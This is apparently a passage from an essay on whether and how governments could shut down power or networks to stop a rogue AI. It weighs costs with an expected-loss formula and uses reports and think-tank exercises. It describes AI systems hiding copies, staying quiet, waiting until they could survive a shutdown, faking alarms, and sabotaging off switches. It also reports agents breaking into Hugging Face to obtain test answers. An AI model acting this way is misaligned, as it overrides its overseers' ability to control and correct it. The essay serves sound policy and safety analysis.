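A shutdown gains little if the AI starts running again when the power returns. Carelessness can be enough to bring an AI back. In 2016, Microsoft turned off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it, because users had taught it to write offensive messages. A week later, staff accidentally put it back online during a test. A rogue AI would probably be harder to keep offline, since Tay was one program on its owner's computers and wasn't hiding.

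Gruetzemacher wants responders to neutralise the AI before they relax any measure, and suggests several ways to make a restart safer in case hidden copies remain. If the government has cut the power but left the networks connected, engineers could disconnect the networks before turning the power back on, so that any copy that restarted would be unable to reach other machines. Data centres could start up in a safe mode that runs only diagnostic tools, and restarting a large power station could require in-person approval from two people.

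These steps would limit what a surviving copy could do, but they wouldn't prove that no copy had survived. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained AI would probably keep quiet, and that people would be tempted to take its silence to mean it was gone. The temptation would grow each day as food and medicine ran short. Ireland's health service took 130 days to restore nearly all its applications after a ransomware attack, and a country could not go without electricity that long while engineers searched for an AI that was better hidden than the ransomware.

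The choice of measure therefore depends partly on how long people could bear each one. A network cut that a country could sustain for two months might achieve more than a blackout it had to abandon after four days.

### The decision as a calculation

The choice can be written as a comparison of expected losses. A shutdown is worth ordering if

*a* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *a* is the probability that the alarm is true, *r* is how much the shutdown would reduce the chance of catastrophe if it is, *L* is the loss in that catastrophe, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. The cost isn't multiplied by *a*, because people die in a blackout whether or not the alarm was true.

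Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people and a shutdown would kill 200,000. Both numbers are invented, although 200,000 is within the range that past blackouts suggest for the whole United States. If the alarm has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and the shutdown would cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points if it is, the shutdown would save 20 million lives on average, a hundred times as many people as it would kill. If the alarm has only a 1 per cent chance of being true and the reduction is only 0.1 percentage points, the shutdown would save 10,000 lives on average and kill 200,000 people.

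| Chance that the alarm is true | Shutdown cuts the risk by 0.1 points | By 2 points | By 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 lives | 200,000 lives | 2 million lives |
| 10% | 100,000 lives | 2 million lives | 20 million lives |
| 50% | 500,000 lives | 10 million lives | 100 million lives |

With these figures, a shutdown breaks even when *a* multiplied by *r* is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. This threshold is low only because the assumed loss is enormous. If nobody questions the other numbers, the formula can justify almost any measure against a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. The value of *r* needs the most scrutiny because it depends on engineering: where the copies are, what they need to run, and how much of that a shutdown would take away.

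The reduction in risk also has to be compared with what the next best option would achieve. Suppose a blackout would cut the risk by 20 points, but closing a few known data centres would cut it by 18 and kill almost nobody. The blackout then adds only two points. With a 1 per cent chance that the alarm is true, it would save an expected 200,000 more lives than closing the data centres, compared with 2 million more than doing nothing. The blackout itself would kill the same number of people in either comparison.

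The formula counts all deaths equally. Many people think it is worse for a government to kill its own citizens than to fail to save others. Someone who gave the deaths from the shutdown ten times as much weight would still approve the first example above, where the shutdown is expected to save a hundred times as many lives as it takes, but would reject any shutdown expected to save only slightly more lives than it takes.

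### False alarms and the time to check

The chance that an alarm is true depends on how rare real emergencies are and how good the detector is. Suppose a real emergency happens once a century and a monitoring system catches 90 per cent of them. If the system also gives one false alarm every 20 years, an alarm has about a 15 per cent chance of being true. If it gives one every two years, the chance is less than 2 per cent. At that rate, a country that shut itself down at every alarm would suffer dozens of needless blackouts in a century, and people would stop obeying the order long before the century ended.

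If officials check an alarm before ordering a shutdown, the AI could spread in the meantime. Suppose, in the example with a 10 per cent chance of a true alarm and a 20-point reduction in risk, that a few hours of investigation would settle whether the alarm was true. If the shutdown's benefit fell from 20 points to below 19.82 in those hours, it would have been better on average to act at once.

The answer changes if the catastrophe would kill 10 million people instead of a billion. Shutting down at once would then save an average of 200,000 lives but cause 200,000 deaths, for no net gain. Waiting would save about 130,000 lives on balance, even if the benefit of a shutdown fell to 15 points in the meantime, because investigators would usually find that no shutdown was needed. Officials should therefore be most willing to wait when the threat is serious but limited. They could also use the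 time to take less harmful steps, such as isolating the suspected data centre.

If a country would black itself out on strong enough evidence of a rogue AI, anyone able to fake that evidence could kill thousands of people without attacking any power stations. A hostile government might do this, or an AI trying to weaken people. The RAND players worried that other countries would take advantage while the United States was dealing with a cyberattack.

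Real evidence may be unreliable too. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that researchers have found this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's motives accurately. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their written reasoning.

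Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for the widest shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much harm. The one exception is for cases where an AI has left leaders unable to give the order or nobody can reach them. An AI could set off such a trigger, though, by cutting leaders' communications. Requiring several people in different places to confirm an emergency in person would make one harder to fake, but it would also slow every real shutdown.

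### Whether a cut hurts people more than the AI

*r* can be negative. If defenders have a 60 per cent chance of stopping the AI with the power on but only a 50 per cent chance with the power off, a shutdown makes a catastrophe more likely and also kills people itself. Vermeer raises this problem for electromagnetic pulses, but it also applies to ordinary shutdowns, since engineers would have to organise the AI's removal without the internet.

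Time also favours a hidden AI. People in a city need clean water within days, while a copy on a disk can wait indefinitely.

On the other hand, an AI can't act while its machines are off. If it is running factories, controlling drones or attacking hospitals, a power cut stops much of that immediately, and an AI that still relies on people to repair its hardware could struggle to keep running after a few months. A cut is therefore most useful against an AI that is doing rapid harm through machines that need power, and least useful against one that has already spread and can wait.

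A shutdown would be more likely to be worthwhile if defenders could keep some of their own equipment running. One of the RAND groups pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecoms, and asked for a secure emergency communications system. All four groups wanted backups that could replace compromised infrastructure. If engineers had their own power and a network that had never been connected to the internet, a shutdown would slow the AI more than it slowed them.

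### An AI that waits

A sufficiently capable AI might foresee a shutdown and behave well until it could survive one. Meanwhile, it might spread quietly and make itself useful so that people came to depend on it. *Can't we just unplug it?* describes how an AI could gain power too quickly for people to react, and how people who depended on it could be unwilling to turn it off even if they had time.

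But waiting is risky for the AI too. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the next model may have different goals or be better at catching the current one. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI that expects to be replaced might take large risks. The essay *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* gives another reason the AI might not wait. To pass on its goals, a rogue AI might have to design a successor that shared them, an alignment problem that human researchers haven't solved. If it judged this too dangerous, it might decide to escape and protect itself instead.

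The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that AIs don't always wait. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face long before they could have survived a determined response. However, they were trying to get the answers to a test and weren't planning to take power. We also wouldn't have a record of an AI that was waiting successfully, so we can learn little from the known cases about how many might be patient.

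A shutdown should therefore work best against early, impatient or clumsy systems. These may well be the first to cause an emergency, but a country that has stopped several of them shouldn't assume that it could stop the next one.

### The view that nothing would work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity would, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI it built (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). They expect humanity to lose any conflict with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. "The contest wouldn't even be close," according to the book's description on Schweitzer Online. An AI that planned much better than its opponents would know about their off switches and deal with them before showing any hostility.

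If they are right, *r* is practically zero against a superintelligence, and a shutdown would only add to the deaths. They do support off switches at an earlier stage, to prevent a superintelligence from being built. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI chips and data centres should be designed so that regulators can shut them off rapidly.

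Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would really defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that even a superintelligence would be limited by physics, computation and information theory. It could not, for example, run on a chip without electricity.

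Physical limits are some comfort, but people still have to know which chips to switch off. Safeguards that look physical can also fail, even against human attackers. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached computers that weren't connected to the internet, probably on USB sticks that people carried in.

A leader can take the pessimistic view seriously and still consider a shutdown. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a shutdown would do nothing and a 10 per cent chance that it would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. The average reduction is two points. In the billion-life example, with a 10 per cent chance that the alarm is true, the shutdown would still save ten times as many people as it kills, on average. The leader would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that a shutdown was useless before the expected deaths exceeded the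 expected lives saved. Even so, preventing such a system from being built would be far better than relying on a shutdown.

### Preparation lowers the price

Governments can't do much about *L*, but they can reduce *C* before an emergency. Gruetzemacher recommends starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe and no country has acted on their findings. Medicines and backup power are also priorities. So is heating in cold countries, where a winter gas shortage could be especially dangerous. Water companies could keep manual controls, and separable networks would let the government avoid cutting off everyone at once.

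In the invented example, reducing the deaths from 200,000 to 20,000 would lower the break-even point from one in 5,000 to one in 50,000. A shutdown that saved only 10,000 lives on average would still not be justified. Preparation would also give engineers more time to find hidden copies, because the country could manage without some services for longer.

Gruetzemacher argues that it would also make leaders more willing to act, which would make the threat of a shutdown more credible. An AI considering taking control would then have more reason not to try. But deterrence works only on an AI that wants to survive, understands the threat and believes it. An AI that knew people were ready to use the switch might equally sabotage it first.

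Dependence on AI would make a shutdown more disruptive. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* warns that turning off an AI built deeply into the economy could be as disruptive as turning off the internet. It recommends keeping any AI that might need to be shut down out of critical systems, avoiding reliance on a single model, and rehearsing the procedure. Companies are becoming more dependent on AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which almost a quarter of firms already using AI were making at least moderate use of agents, and only one in five said they had mature rules for governing them.

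Jackson gives governments a more selfish reason to prepare. Countries that can limit the damage from AI accidents will keep more of the technology's benefits, so they could overtake rivals that developed advanced AI first. Jackson uses civil defence and preparations against terrorism as models. Much of this work would be worthwhile even without a rogue AI, since a water pump with a generator is just as useful after a storm.

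A less harmful shutdown is also easier to misuse. Iran's domestic network, for example, helped its government keep most people off the global internet for 88 days in 2026. A democracy that made its networks separable would give future governments the same ability, so it would need strict limits on who could order a shutdown and a date on which each order expired. An AI could wait for that date, so the law would have to let officials renew the order if they could show that the AI was still there.
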